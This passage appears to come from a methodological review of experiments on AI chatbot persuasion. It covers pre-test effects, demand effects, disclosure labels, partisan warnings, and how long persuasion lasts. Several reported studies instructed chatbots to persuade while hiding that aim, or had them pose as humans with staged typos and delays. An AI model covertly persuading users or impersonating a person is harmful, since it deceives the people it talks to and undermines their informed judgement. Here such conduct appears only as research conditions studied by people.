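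Across the three samples, the estimate was smaller with repeated measurement in 16 of 18 comparisons. Only five of those reductions were statistically significant on their own, but together they average 20% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 29%). The average was 21% in the three experiments that followed the Solomon pattern, which are the closest match to a chatbot trial.

The large exception is the opioid clinic experiment, in which participants considered a treatment centre either a quarter of a mile or two miles from home. People who answered about both distances may have noticed the contrast and exaggerated it in their answers. But the same experiment showed almost no difference on Lucid and a slight shrinkage on AmeriSpeak, so chance is also plausible. With 18 comparisons, at least one result this extreme (p = 0.004) would occur about 7% of the time even if repeated measurement had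 no influence.

Jordan and colleagues could not separate priming, consistency and demand, but they found a hint that consistency matters. In the three Solomon-type experiments, they asked people after the second answer whether their view had changed. Among those whose answers had changed, 39% described the change correctly, half said there had been none, and the rest reported a change in the wrong direction. The treatment effect shrank by 54% among people who correctly reported how their answers had changed, or that they hadn't, and by only 2% among everyone else. People who remember their first answer may feel more pressure to stick to it.

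Jordan and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. People who changed in response to the treatment were more likely to misjudge their own change, so sorting participants by accuracy puts many of them in the inaccurate group. This could produce the same pattern without any pressure to be consistent.

### Spacing the two questions

Researchers often put the two questions far apart so that people forget their first answer. Jordan and colleagues randomly varied the gap from zero to about 20 units of survey content, each roughly the length of one question. They expected more bias when the questions were close together, but the effect shrank slightly more as the gap grew, by about 1.4% of its average size per unit.

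The researchers treat this influence as small, although it would add up to about 14% over ten questions. The gap itself may not be the cause, because participants with a longer gap had also taken part in more of the other experiments in between. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers can place the questions back to back if they must, but still suggest putting unrelated content between them where there is room. Most people finished the surveys in five to ten minutes, so the results don't apply to gaps of days or weeks.

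### What the first question buys

The benefit of a pre-test is precision. Much of the variation in final answers comes from differences that existed before the study began, and the first answer allows researchers to remove that part. If the first and final answers correlate at *r*, the first explains a share *r*² of the variation in the final ones. The required sample therefore changes by a simple factor:

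> sample needed with pre-test ≈ (1 − r²) × sample needed without it

If pre-test and post-test answers correlate at r = 0.8, adjusting for the pre-test multiplies the variance by 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so 360 people give the same precision as 1,000 without a pre-test. At r = 0.5, researchers would still need 750. The standard error falls with the square root of this factor, so at r = 0.8 it drops by 40% for the same sample size. Jordan and colleagues found a median drop of 41% in the three Solomon-type experiments and 49% across all 18 comparisons.

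The formula applies when researchers adjust the final answer statistically for the first one. If they instead subtract the first answer from the final one, and the answers vary equally at both times, the factor is 2(1 − r). At r = 0.8 this is 0.40, nearly as good as adjusting, but at r = 0.3 it is 1.4, which is worse than having no pre-test.

Diaz and Rossiter (2026) point out in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* that the saving also depends on keeping participants. A longer questionnaire may make some people drop out, and the precision gain disappears once the share lost exceeds *r*², which is 64% of the sample at *r* = 0.8 but only 9% at *r* = 0.3.

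Jordan and colleagues simulated a study with a true effect of 0.20 SD, assuming that a pre-test shrinks the measured effect by 20% and halves the standard error. With about 400 people, the estimate was off by an average of 0.052 SD with a pre-test and 0.079 SD without one. The chance of detecting the effect was 89% with the pre-test and 52% without. With about 1,600 people, the two designs were equally accurate, because the larger sample reduced the random error but not the shrinkage.

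They therefore recommend repeated measurement by default, except for very sensitive topics and for large studies of strong effects where the exact size of the effect matters. The revised version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, is a little more cautious. It recommends repeated measurement in "many" applications, where the earlier title had "most".

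Some AI persuasion trials fit the exception for large studies. For an effect of 0.36 SD, typical of a single conversation with an AI, designs with and without a pre-test are equally accurate at about 500 people under the same assumptions. A trial with several thousand participants would estimate the size of the effect more accurately without a pre-test. The researchers might still want one to find out whose views the conversation changed, or to choose participants. In the conspiracy trial by Costello and colleagues, for example, the first rating determined who could take part.

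### When one person has several conversations

Questioning and treating the same person repeatedly creates a related problem called carryover, in which an earlier treatment alters the response to a later one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) avoided one form of carryover by never asking participants whether their partner seemed human or artificial. Most participants had several conversations, and the question could have affected the next one.

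A statistical test that finds no carryover is weak evidence that there is none. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) added artificial carryover to data from Clifford and colleagues' welfare-wording experiment, which had 453 participants. They subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen the wordings in one particular order. This moved the estimate by 0.10 points, more than a third of the measured effect of 0.28, but the usual test did not detect the carryover.

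Liu and Zhang nonetheless support such designs when the main question is whether an effect exists and in which direction. In the eight papers they analysed, carryover would on average have needed to be more than three times its estimated size to make the results statistically insignificant. They recommend reporting this margin instead of relying on a test that found no carryover.

### Which way the bias runs

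In studies with a randomised control group, asking the question beforehand mostly makes the measured effect smaller. People often suspect that it exaggerates effects, because repeating the question could prompt participants to show a change. If the 20% shrinkage applied to AI conversations, a measured effect of 0.36 SD would correspond to 0.45 SD among people who never answered the first question, and a reassuring upper limit of 0.10 SD would become 0.125 SD.

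Despite this finding, the raw change in a study without a control group still includes regression to the mean and the other confounds. Jordan and colleagues had a comparison group in both designs.

The 20% may also not apply to long persuasive dialogues, because the treatments in these experiments were only a sentence or a short paragraph. In *The AI's Poker Face*, participants spoke with an AI about feminism for an average of ten minutes and 16 turns. A conversation of that length gives people more time to forget their first rating, but also more chances to defend it aloud. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views, which may have made them more committed to those views.

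Neither Clifford and colleagues nor Jordan and colleagues tested wellbeing scales, and answering questions about loneliness might prompt people to do something about it. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, a research protocol on health trials, describes a similar problem with pedometers, which can encourage people to walk more. If both groups in an exercise trial wear one, the programme looks less effective than it would if compared with people who wore none. Measuring one group more often than the other can also bias the result. If a companion app asks its users about their mood every day while the control group answers only at the start and end, the daily questions become part of the treatment.

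### When the conversation changes what the question means

A before-and-after comparison depends on people understanding the question in the same way both times. Response shift occurs when the experience under study changes that understanding. This could have happened in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Participants rated their general trust in AI, and some then read a warning. All of them talked with a language model that tried to change their views, then rated their trust again.

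A participant might first take "trust" to mean expecting correct facts, and choose 70. After the warning and the conversation, they might take it to mean expecting no manipulation, and choose 50. If they still think chatbots are as accurate as before, and always doubted the motives behind them, the 20-point fall would reflect only a different reading of the question. A real change in opinion can also be hidden in the scores if the person's idea of a high score has shifted too.

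A control group removes response shift only if it has the same experience as the treatment group. In this procedure, both groups talk with a persuasive model, so reinterpretation caused by the conversation cancels out if it is equal in both, but reinterpretation caused by the warning does not.

Narrower questions leave less room for people to change what they understand by "trust" between the two surveys. Researchers could ask separately how often a chatbot gives correct medical information and how likely it is to hide a motive. They could also use a retrospective pre-test, which asks people afterwards to rate their earlier trust as they now understand the word. But that relies on people remembering what they used to think, and in experiments by Jordan and colleagues, half of those whose answers changed said minutes later that their views had stayed the same.

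## Experiments that vary what participants are told about the AI

Before participants chat, the survey usually introduces the AI as well as asking the first set of questions. It might describe the AI as a research tool, an expert or a campaigner, and people may respond differently to the same arguments depending on the description. Researchers can randomise the description while everyone uses the same AI. The description may change people's answers directly, and it may also change what they type and therefore how the AI replies.

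### Revealing the chatbot's aim

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr studied whether telling people that a chatbot is an AI makes it less persuasive, and whether revealing the chatbot's aim has a larger effect. They recruited 1,500 UK adults in late July 2026, a week before an EU rule took effect requiring chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

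The researchers reused the procedure of a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Each participant rated one of 60 policies, chatted with an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The survey described the chat to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal.

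About a third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw a card before the chat stating that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. For the remaining third, the card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion without telling them it was doing so, and quoted those instructions. The server running the chatbot had no record of which card each participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to the card.

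| What participants saw | Number of people | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label, persuasive aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The AI label made practically no difference. After adjustment for the first ratings, the two groups differed by 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). The whole interval lies within the equivalence bound that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had preregistered, which was 3.7 points in either direction, or about 0.15 SD. The groups would still have counted as equivalent with a bound as tight as 2.1 points.

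Participants probably learned little from the label. 98% of the unlabelled group and 99% of each of the other groups chose "AI chatbot" when asked afterwards whom they had talked with. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

Revealing the aim and instructions, by contrast, reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). People who saw this card rated the chatbot as more manipulative and reported arguing against it more in their heads. They also disagreed more openly in the chat, where 15.5% used a phrase such as "not convinced" or "I doubt", compared with 7.1% of the unlabelled group.

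### Were people just obliging the chatbot?

The longer card made it obvious which answer the chatbot was promoting. If participants had mainly been going along with the chatbot, the card should have increased the shift, but the shift fell by half.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the demand explanation, in which people comply more as the aim becomes clearer. It doesn't rule out compliance in the unlabelled group. Those participants already knew that a campaign was promoting the policy, and they scored about 4.6 out of 7 for awareness of being persuaded. They may have learned little from the card about which way the chatbot was trying to move them, but a lot about its honesty. Someone might go along with a friendly, well-informed partner and stop on learning that it had been instructed to hide its goal. Some of the missing 6.8 points would then reflect a drop in politeness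 rather than in persuasion.

The card also stated the campaign's aim, not the researchers', so a participant could want to help the researchers and frustrate the campaign. The card appeared on the researchers' survey page, with a box that began "Important", and the button to continue took at least ten seconds to appear. A participant eager to help might conclude that the study was about whether warnings protect people and hold their rating steady, which would make disclosure look more protective than it is. Researchers could check for this by telling half of each group that the research team expects the disclosure to weaken the chatbot's effect, and the other half that the team expects no difference.

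The card combined the persuasive aim, the method and the instruction to conceal the aim, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Not everyone took the card in, as only 79% correctly recalled the disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced the shift by 8.6 points among people who recalled it because they had seen it. This estimate assumes that the card had no effect on anyone who did not recall it.

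### General warnings and accusations of bias

A much less specific message can also weaken persuasion. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand warned some participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. In the first, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also read which side the AI would take.

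Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the shift by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), but that percentage is less certain than the interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the same data in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, or about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. The estimate of a quarter is rough because the two methods weight the topics differently. The warnings clearly reduced the shift, but "one-half" is an approximate figure.

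In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, and the version that also named the AI's side reduced it by 3.5. Each estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so naming the side could still matter somewhat. But most of the reduction seems to come from the general warning, which suggests that much of the longer UK card's effect may also have come from making people more wary.

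In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a more pointed accusation, that the AI favours the party the participant opposes. Each of their 2,144 US participants held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and GPT-4.1 argued against it over three rounds. Before the conversation, one group saw only a waiting screen, and another read a general caution that AI systems may be biased. Two more groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The stronger of the two warnings included a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, beside a politician from that party.

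On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and the milder one by 23%. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. People who saw the stronger warning also wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

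The general caution makes this design more informative about demand effects. Anyone who reads a caution about AI may guess that the researchers want them to be sceptical. If the warning groups had differed only from the group that saw a waiting screen, that guess could have explained the result. But both partisan warnings also weakened persuasion significantly more than the general caution did, so the content of the accusation mattered. A partisan warning may still be a stronger hint about what the researchers want than a general one.

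Neither these two papers nor the UK experiment included a group that had no persuasive chat. The comparisons between warned and unwarned people are sound, but each percentage is that difference divided by a raw before-and-after change. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people for holding a misconception, and Orchinik and Rand's AI usually argued against the participant's starting position, so regression to the mean may have added to the raw change. Regression is usually slight within one sitting, but if it accounted for 0.20 of the 1.20 points, the stronger warning would have removed 34% of the persuasion instead of 28%.

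The warnings had less effect on trust than on persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the stronger warning lowered general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 SD. Orchinik and Rand found a fall of 0.8 points on a 100-point scale (interval −2.4 to +0.7). If trust scores have an SD of about 25 points, 0.10 SD is about 2.5 points, so the two results are fairly close even though only the first is statistically significant.

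*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a 15-minute exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. The exercise made them less susceptible to persuasive AI but did not change their trust in AI, and their trust scores did not predict how far the AI persuaded them. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether a chatbot changed users' minds.

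### When people think the AI is human

If an AI persuades people because it is novel or has a reputation for impartiality, it should persuade less when people think they are talking to a person. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or another claim that experts reject. GPT-4o argued against each person's belief for two rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an "expert", which implied a human.

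Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and belief in the other claims by about 5, with no significant difference between the labels. A more human-like AI style made no significant difference either. A Bayesian comparison favoured a statistical model that ignored label and style by about 518,000 to 1. That ratio is the combined evidence against the six terms that the simpler model drops. If each contributed equally, the evidence against any one of them would be about 9 to 1.

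In comments at the end, 45% of the "expert" group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If only half of a group believes a label, the comparison can show only about half of the label's effect. Boissin and colleagues found no difference after excluding the people who suspected an AI, although excluding them weakens the randomisation because suspicion arose after the groups were formed. Dropout was also higher in the "expert" group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the conclusion held when they assumed that dropouts had not changed their minds.

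A later experiment had a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues recruited people in the United States and Britain who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a conspiracy theory each participant held. Belief fell by 7 points among those who thought they were talking with an AI and by 13 points among those who thought it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To make the human identities believable, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

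The researchers also removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the group told it was. They did not screen the AI group in a similar way, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. If the 87 were included and their belief in the conspiracy had fallen by 7 points, as it did in the AI group, the advantage of the human label would shrink from about 6 points to 4. If their belief had not changed, the advantage would be less than 2 points, which this study could not reliably distinguish from zero. The advantage would vanish if their belief had risen by about 5 points.

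Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of AI since the earlier study, or that they are warier of it when the topic is health. The AI was no less persuasive in either experiment when people believed it was human, so its novelty is unlikely to explain the persuasion. If the newer result holds up, trials that tell people they are talking to an AI may understate how persuasive a chatbot posing as a person would be.

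### Expectations and sham AI

How an AI is described can affect how people rate it. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, introduced the same chatbot to different participants as caring, manipulative or having no motives. People who thought it was caring found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

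MIT News reported that the chatbot offered mental health support and that most people who were told it was caring believed this. Freethink reported that fewer than half of those told it was manipulative thought it was malicious. This complicates the comparison, because the researchers could randomise the description but not whether people believed it. Someone who already likes chatbots may be more willing to believe that one is caring and also more inclined to rate it highly.

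Other researchers have removed the AI altogether and used a placebo, a system that people believe is AI but that does nothing. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which participants solved word puzzles without any help. Those who believed that an AI was helping them expected to do better, and their expectations remained higher after they had finished.

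Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, had 64 people identify letters that flashed on a screen. Everyone did the task once while an AI was supposedly adjusting the pace to their stress levels, and once with the AI switched off. On average, they estimated their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. Their performance barely differed, with reaction times of 604 milliseconds with the AI and 611 without it, and accuracy of 90.1% and 89.4%, though the differences were statistically distinguishable from zero.

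About half of these participants had read that the system made people perform worse and feel more stressed, but they too expected it to help. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues made some people prove they had understood the negative description. These people no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall.

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that expectations are easier to change than later ratings or performance. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and pretended in two of three rounds that AI was assisting it. This raised the students' expected performance from 3.6 to about 5.6 out of 7. Their later ratings of workload and usability did not reliably differ between the rounds with and without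 the supposed AI, nor did their speed or accuracy. With only 28 people, however, the researchers could expect to detect only moderate or large effects, and the performance differences Kloft and colleagues found were much smaller.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested language models in longer use. They assigned each of 162 people to one of six models and showed them a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one. Participants then used the model to create an image, write a message and invent funny acronyms. The quality of their work depended on which model they used, but the description had no detectable effect on it.

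Participants' opinions of the model did depend on the description. Before using it, people who read an inflated description rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for those who read an unflattering one. After use, the first group's ratings fell and the second group's rose, but the gap did not fully close. How much a person's rating changed was related to whether the model had met their expectations, but not detectably related to the quality of the work.

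This is a serious problem for before-and-after studies of trust. Suppose both groups had ended at 4.10. A researcher who had advertised an advanced AI would report that using it lowered people's opinion by 0.11 points, while one who had advertised a basic AI would report a rise of 0.14, even though the models and final opinions were the same. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity, or measuring expectations and accounting for them in the analysis.

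### When the chatbot asks for its own rating

Answers can also depend on who asks the question. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues had people work with a computer and then evaluate it. People gave kinder evaluations when that computer asked the questions than when they answered on a different computer or on paper. They seemed to treat the computer as they would a person who asks, "How did I do?" Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) note in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that people respond socially to computers even when they know the system is artificial.

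A similar bias could affect studies in which a chatbot asks about satisfaction or trust at the end of a chat. Suppose people rate their trust at 60 out of 100 on a survey page, talk with the chatbot, and then answer the same question when the chatbot asks it. If politeness adds 5 points, trust will appear to rise to 65 even if the conversation changed nothing. A control conversation removes this error only if a chatbot also asks the control group the final question and people feel equally polite towards it. They may not, because an hour of sympathetic listening probably creates more goodwill than a few questions about cats and dogs.

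The computers in the original experiments were far simpler than current chatbots, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. Researchers could measure it by randomly assigning participants to answer either in the chat or on a separate page. For the main results, it is safer to use a separate page and tell participants that the chatbot will not see their answers.

### What a study should report

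Readers can judge these influences only if they know what participants read and who asked the questions. A report should include at least the following.

- The recruitment text and any screening. Ballot and colleagues sought people who had used chatbots before and had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. Such people may be quicker than others to suspect that a supposed human is an AI.
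- The purpose that participants read before giving their first answer. "A study of AI persuasion" and "a study of online conversations" invite different guesses about what the researchers hope to find.
- The exact wording of every label, description and warning, including those that all groups saw. In the UK experiment, the mention of a campaign can't explain the differences between groups, but the 12.6-point shift comes from people who had read it.
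- Who asked the outcome questions, where they appeared, and whether participants thought the chatbot or its developer would see the answers. Wardle and colleagues also recommend finding out before and during the chat how people understand the chatbot, which most persuasion trials don't do.
- What the researchers revealed in the debriefing, and when. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told participants at the end that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them. If researchers do this before a follow-up a month later, they will measure what is left of the effect after people have learned about the persuasion, which may be less than would have lasted otherwise.

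Asking participants whether they believed a cover story before or after the debriefing can also affect their answers. Kloft and colleagues asked after revealing that there was no AI, and only 27 of 64 people said they had fully believed the cover story. von Felten and colleagues asked about deception before revealing it, and none of their 28 participants said they had suspected anything. The different cover stories may explain some of this gap, but people who have just learned of a trick may also be reluctant to admit that they fell for it.

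## Single-conversation persuasion trials and what remains weeks or months later

Most evidence on AI persuasion comes from trials in which people talk with an AI for about ten minutes and rate their views straight afterwards. A few research teams have questioned the same people again weeks or months later to measure how much of the effect lasts. Some researchers also cite these follow-ups as evidence that participants really changed their minds and were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

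Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran an unusually large set of such trials. In three experiments, UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. There were 76,977 participants in all, although some took part more than once and the number of different people was 42,357. The steps were typical of the field:

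1. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a 0–100 scale, using three questions, and explained their view in writing.
2. A computer randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for the position or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.
3. Those with the AI exchanged between 2 and 10 turns with it. The average conversation lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes.
4. Everyone answered the same three questions again and explained any change in their ratings.
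5. The researchers debriefed them.
6. A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants about their views once more.

The immediate effect is the difference between the groups' ratings at step 4, adjusted for their ratings at step 1. The lasting effect is the same comparison at step 6. Retention is the lasting effect divided by the immediate effect. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated it only from people who had talked with GPT-4o and answered both times, so that a change in who took part could not be mistaken for a change in opinion.

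### How much was left

The most durable result comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory they had named fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later.

Effects on political opinions faded more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% of the effect remained after a month for one set of issues and 42% for another. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk for three rounds with an AI that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, about two months before the 2024 election. The conversations moved people by about 3 points on a 100-point scale running from one candidate to the other. About a third of that shift remained an average of 41 days later.

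The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded people to give money to charity, but that effect was no longer detectable about four and a half months later.

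| Trial | Outcome | Immediate effect | Follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Fall of about 20% | 2 months | No detectable fading |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Views on UK policies | About 9 points | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference for Harris or Trump | About 3 points | 41 days on average | About a third |
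| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | Views on UK policies | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 1.9 points (14%) |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | Share of a £1 bonus given to charity | 21.3 percentage points | About 4.5 months | Not detectable |

Similar percentages can represent different amounts. A third of the effect on American voters is about 1 point out of 100, while 36–42% of the effect on British policy views is between 3 and 4 points.

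It is unclear why the conspiracy result lasted so much better, but one possible reason is what participants heard afterwards. Voters in autumn 2024 kept hearing about both candidates, while people who had begun to doubt a conspiracy theory may have gone weeks without encountering it again. The trials also differed in their AI models, participants and questions, so this is only a guess.

### Comparing persuaders with each other

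A control conversation does not rule out demand effects, because only the treated group has a conversation that is obviously meant to persuade. The control group also spends no time thinking about the issue. Someone who types about immigration for ten minutes might reach a firmer view even if the AI said nothing persuasive.

Lin and colleagues dealt with the second problem by comparing two AIs that argued for opposite candidates. Both groups discussed the election, so a difference between them can't be explained by merely thinking about it, or by any other influence that pushes everyone the same way. Demand effects can explain a difference, because participants may politely report moving toward whichever candidate their AI supported. If each AI truly moves people by 1 point and politeness adds half a point in the same direction, the groups end up 3 points apart, of which 1 point is politeness.

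Comparing two persuaders arguing for the same side is a better test of demand effects, because participants in both groups can guess the aim equally well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* contains many such comparisons. Participants rated one of ten UK policy positions, then talked by text with a persuader without being told whether it was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included randomly chosen crowd workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000.

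| Persuader | Effect compared with a control conversation (points) |
|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 13 |

The AI without limits moved people 8.2 points further than the crowd workers did (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 9.7). If participants had simply obliged anyone who was plainly trying to persuade them, the rows would be similar. If participants were equally obliging towards every persuader, and the crowd workers did not push anyone's real opinion the wrong way, compliance could account for at most 4.7 points of the AI's immediate effect, and at least 8.2 points would be real.

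The assumption of equal compliance is open to doubt, because a participant who thinks the study is a test of arguments may move the slider further for a better-argued case without adopting the view. When the researchers limited the AI's speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and participants rated its arguments 11.8 points lower. Most people in these experiments also took part more than once, on different issues, so many knew by their second session what kind of study it was. The AI's advantage over humans still held when the researchers looked only at first sessions.

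Other comparisons point the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4o instead of talking with it. The message made its aim as plain as the conversation did, but the conversation moved people 2.9 points further. In a Canadian experiment, Lin and colleagues told some of the AIs to campaign without facts or evidence, and these AIs used stories and metaphors instead. The share of people who said they would vote for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after talking with an ordinary pro-Poilievre AI, but by only 2.5 after talking with one that avoided facts. Participants could almost certainly tell which candidate either AI supported.

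### What the referees objected to

*Nature* published the referees' reports on the voter study and the researchers' replies under the manuscript's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One referee was concerned that people who agree to talk with a chatbot for several minutes may be unusually open to new arguments. Lin and colleagues accepted this and added to the paper that people who join survey panels and choose AI studies may show larger effects than others. Random assignment can't remove this problem, because it only divides people who have already agreed to take part. Long political conversations with a chatbot may also be rare outside paid surveys. Demand effects were not among the referees' main objections.

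The same referee asked for a correction for multiple testing, since a researcher who examines dozens of results will find some that look significant by chance. Lin and colleagues at first declined. They said that they had preregistered one or two main outcomes per experiment, with an obvious expected direction, and that such corrections change which results count as significant but not the size of the effects. When the referee asked again, they added corrected values throughout and labelled their exploratory analyses. Only one result stopped being significant, a difference between strong supporters and strong opponents of legalising psychedelics in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure.

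In their signed review, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu noted that supporters and opponents had different kinds of conversation, because the AI was told not only to win support for its candidate but also to encourage supporters to vote and discourage opponents from voting. The AI moved opponents' preferences more, but this doesn't show that opponents are easier to persuade. Many supporters also had little room to move because they started at or near the end of the scale. The researchers removed the turnout instructions from the later Canadian experiment.

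Nai and Vargiu also asked how the researchers had introduced the AI. Lin and colleagues replied that they had told participants the study was about how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". This hid the researchers' aim at the start, although three rounds of praise for one candidate would have made it fairly clear. The description may also have made the AI more persuasive than it would have been if participants had been told it was campaigning. In the UK disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, learning that a chatbot had instructions to persuade halved its effect.

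### Does a lasting effect rule out demand?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* concludes from its follow-up that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Someone who changed their rating out of politeness in November has little reason to do so again the following September, when no one is trying to persuade them.

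The argument is reasonable for the part of the effect that lasts. It says much less about the part that disappeared, as becomes clear if the two measurements are written out:

> immediate effect = real change + compliance
>
> follow-up effect = real change that has lasted + compliance that has lasted

If all the compliance has gone by the follow-up, and the real change has not grown in the meantime, the real change at the start was at least as large as the follow-up effect. In the study of expert persuaders, at least 1.9 of the original 12.9 points would then have been real. The other 11 could have been real opinions that people later forgot or abandoned, or polite answers that they had no reason to repeat. The table shows three possible histories that would produce the same data.

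| | Real change at first | Compliance at first | Share of real change that lasted | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only forgetting | 12.9 | 0 | 15% | 1.9 |
| Some of each | 6.5 | 6.4 | 29% | 1.9 |
| Only compliance fading | 1.9 | 11.0 | 100% | 1.9 |

The 1.9 points are only an estimate of the minimum real change. The confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so the minimum could be less than half a point. In the conspiracy trial by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, by contrast, the effect did not noticeably fade, so the minimum is close to the whole immediate effect. Compliance could explain that result only if participants had kept it up for two months.

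The range from the floor to the immediate effect also assumes that participants did not resist by understating how much they had changed. If enough of them did, compliance was negative on average and the real change was larger than the immediate effect.

Comparing the AI with the human persuaders helps narrow the range. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the AI's lead over them shrank by about three-quarters, from 5.6 points to 1.5. If participants were equally obliging towards AI and human persuaders, compliance cancels out of that lead, leaving only a difference in real opinion change. On this assumption, real changes of opinion fade a great deal over ten months.

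The follow-up estimates are too imprecise to work out compliance from that rate of fading. If 27% of any real change survives (1.5 ÷ 5.6), the AI's surviving 1.9 points would have started as about 7.1, leaving 5.8 points of compliance. But if there were no compliance and both effects shrank to one-seventh of their original size, the AI would have had about 1.8 points left and the humans about 1.0, both well within the margins of error. The 5.8 figure also conflicts with the earlier comparison, because random crowd workers had a total effect of only 4.7 points.

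More frequent follow-ups would help distinguish compliance from forgetting. Compliance that depends on being in the middle of a study should be gone by the next day, when most people will still remember the arguments. If an effect of 10 points fell to 5 overnight and then declined slowly, compliance would be a plausible reason for the first drop. If it was still 9 the next day and 4 a month later, forgetting would be more likely.

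The existing follow-ups were done too late to reveal such a pattern, but they suggest that most of the loss comes early. If an effect kept falling by 60% a month, roughly the loss that Hackenburg and colleagues found in the first month, about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months. The later study found that 14% remained. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is loose. Ordinary forgetting usually produces a steep early fall followed by a slow decline, and fading compliance would too.

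### Remembered answers and familiar researchers

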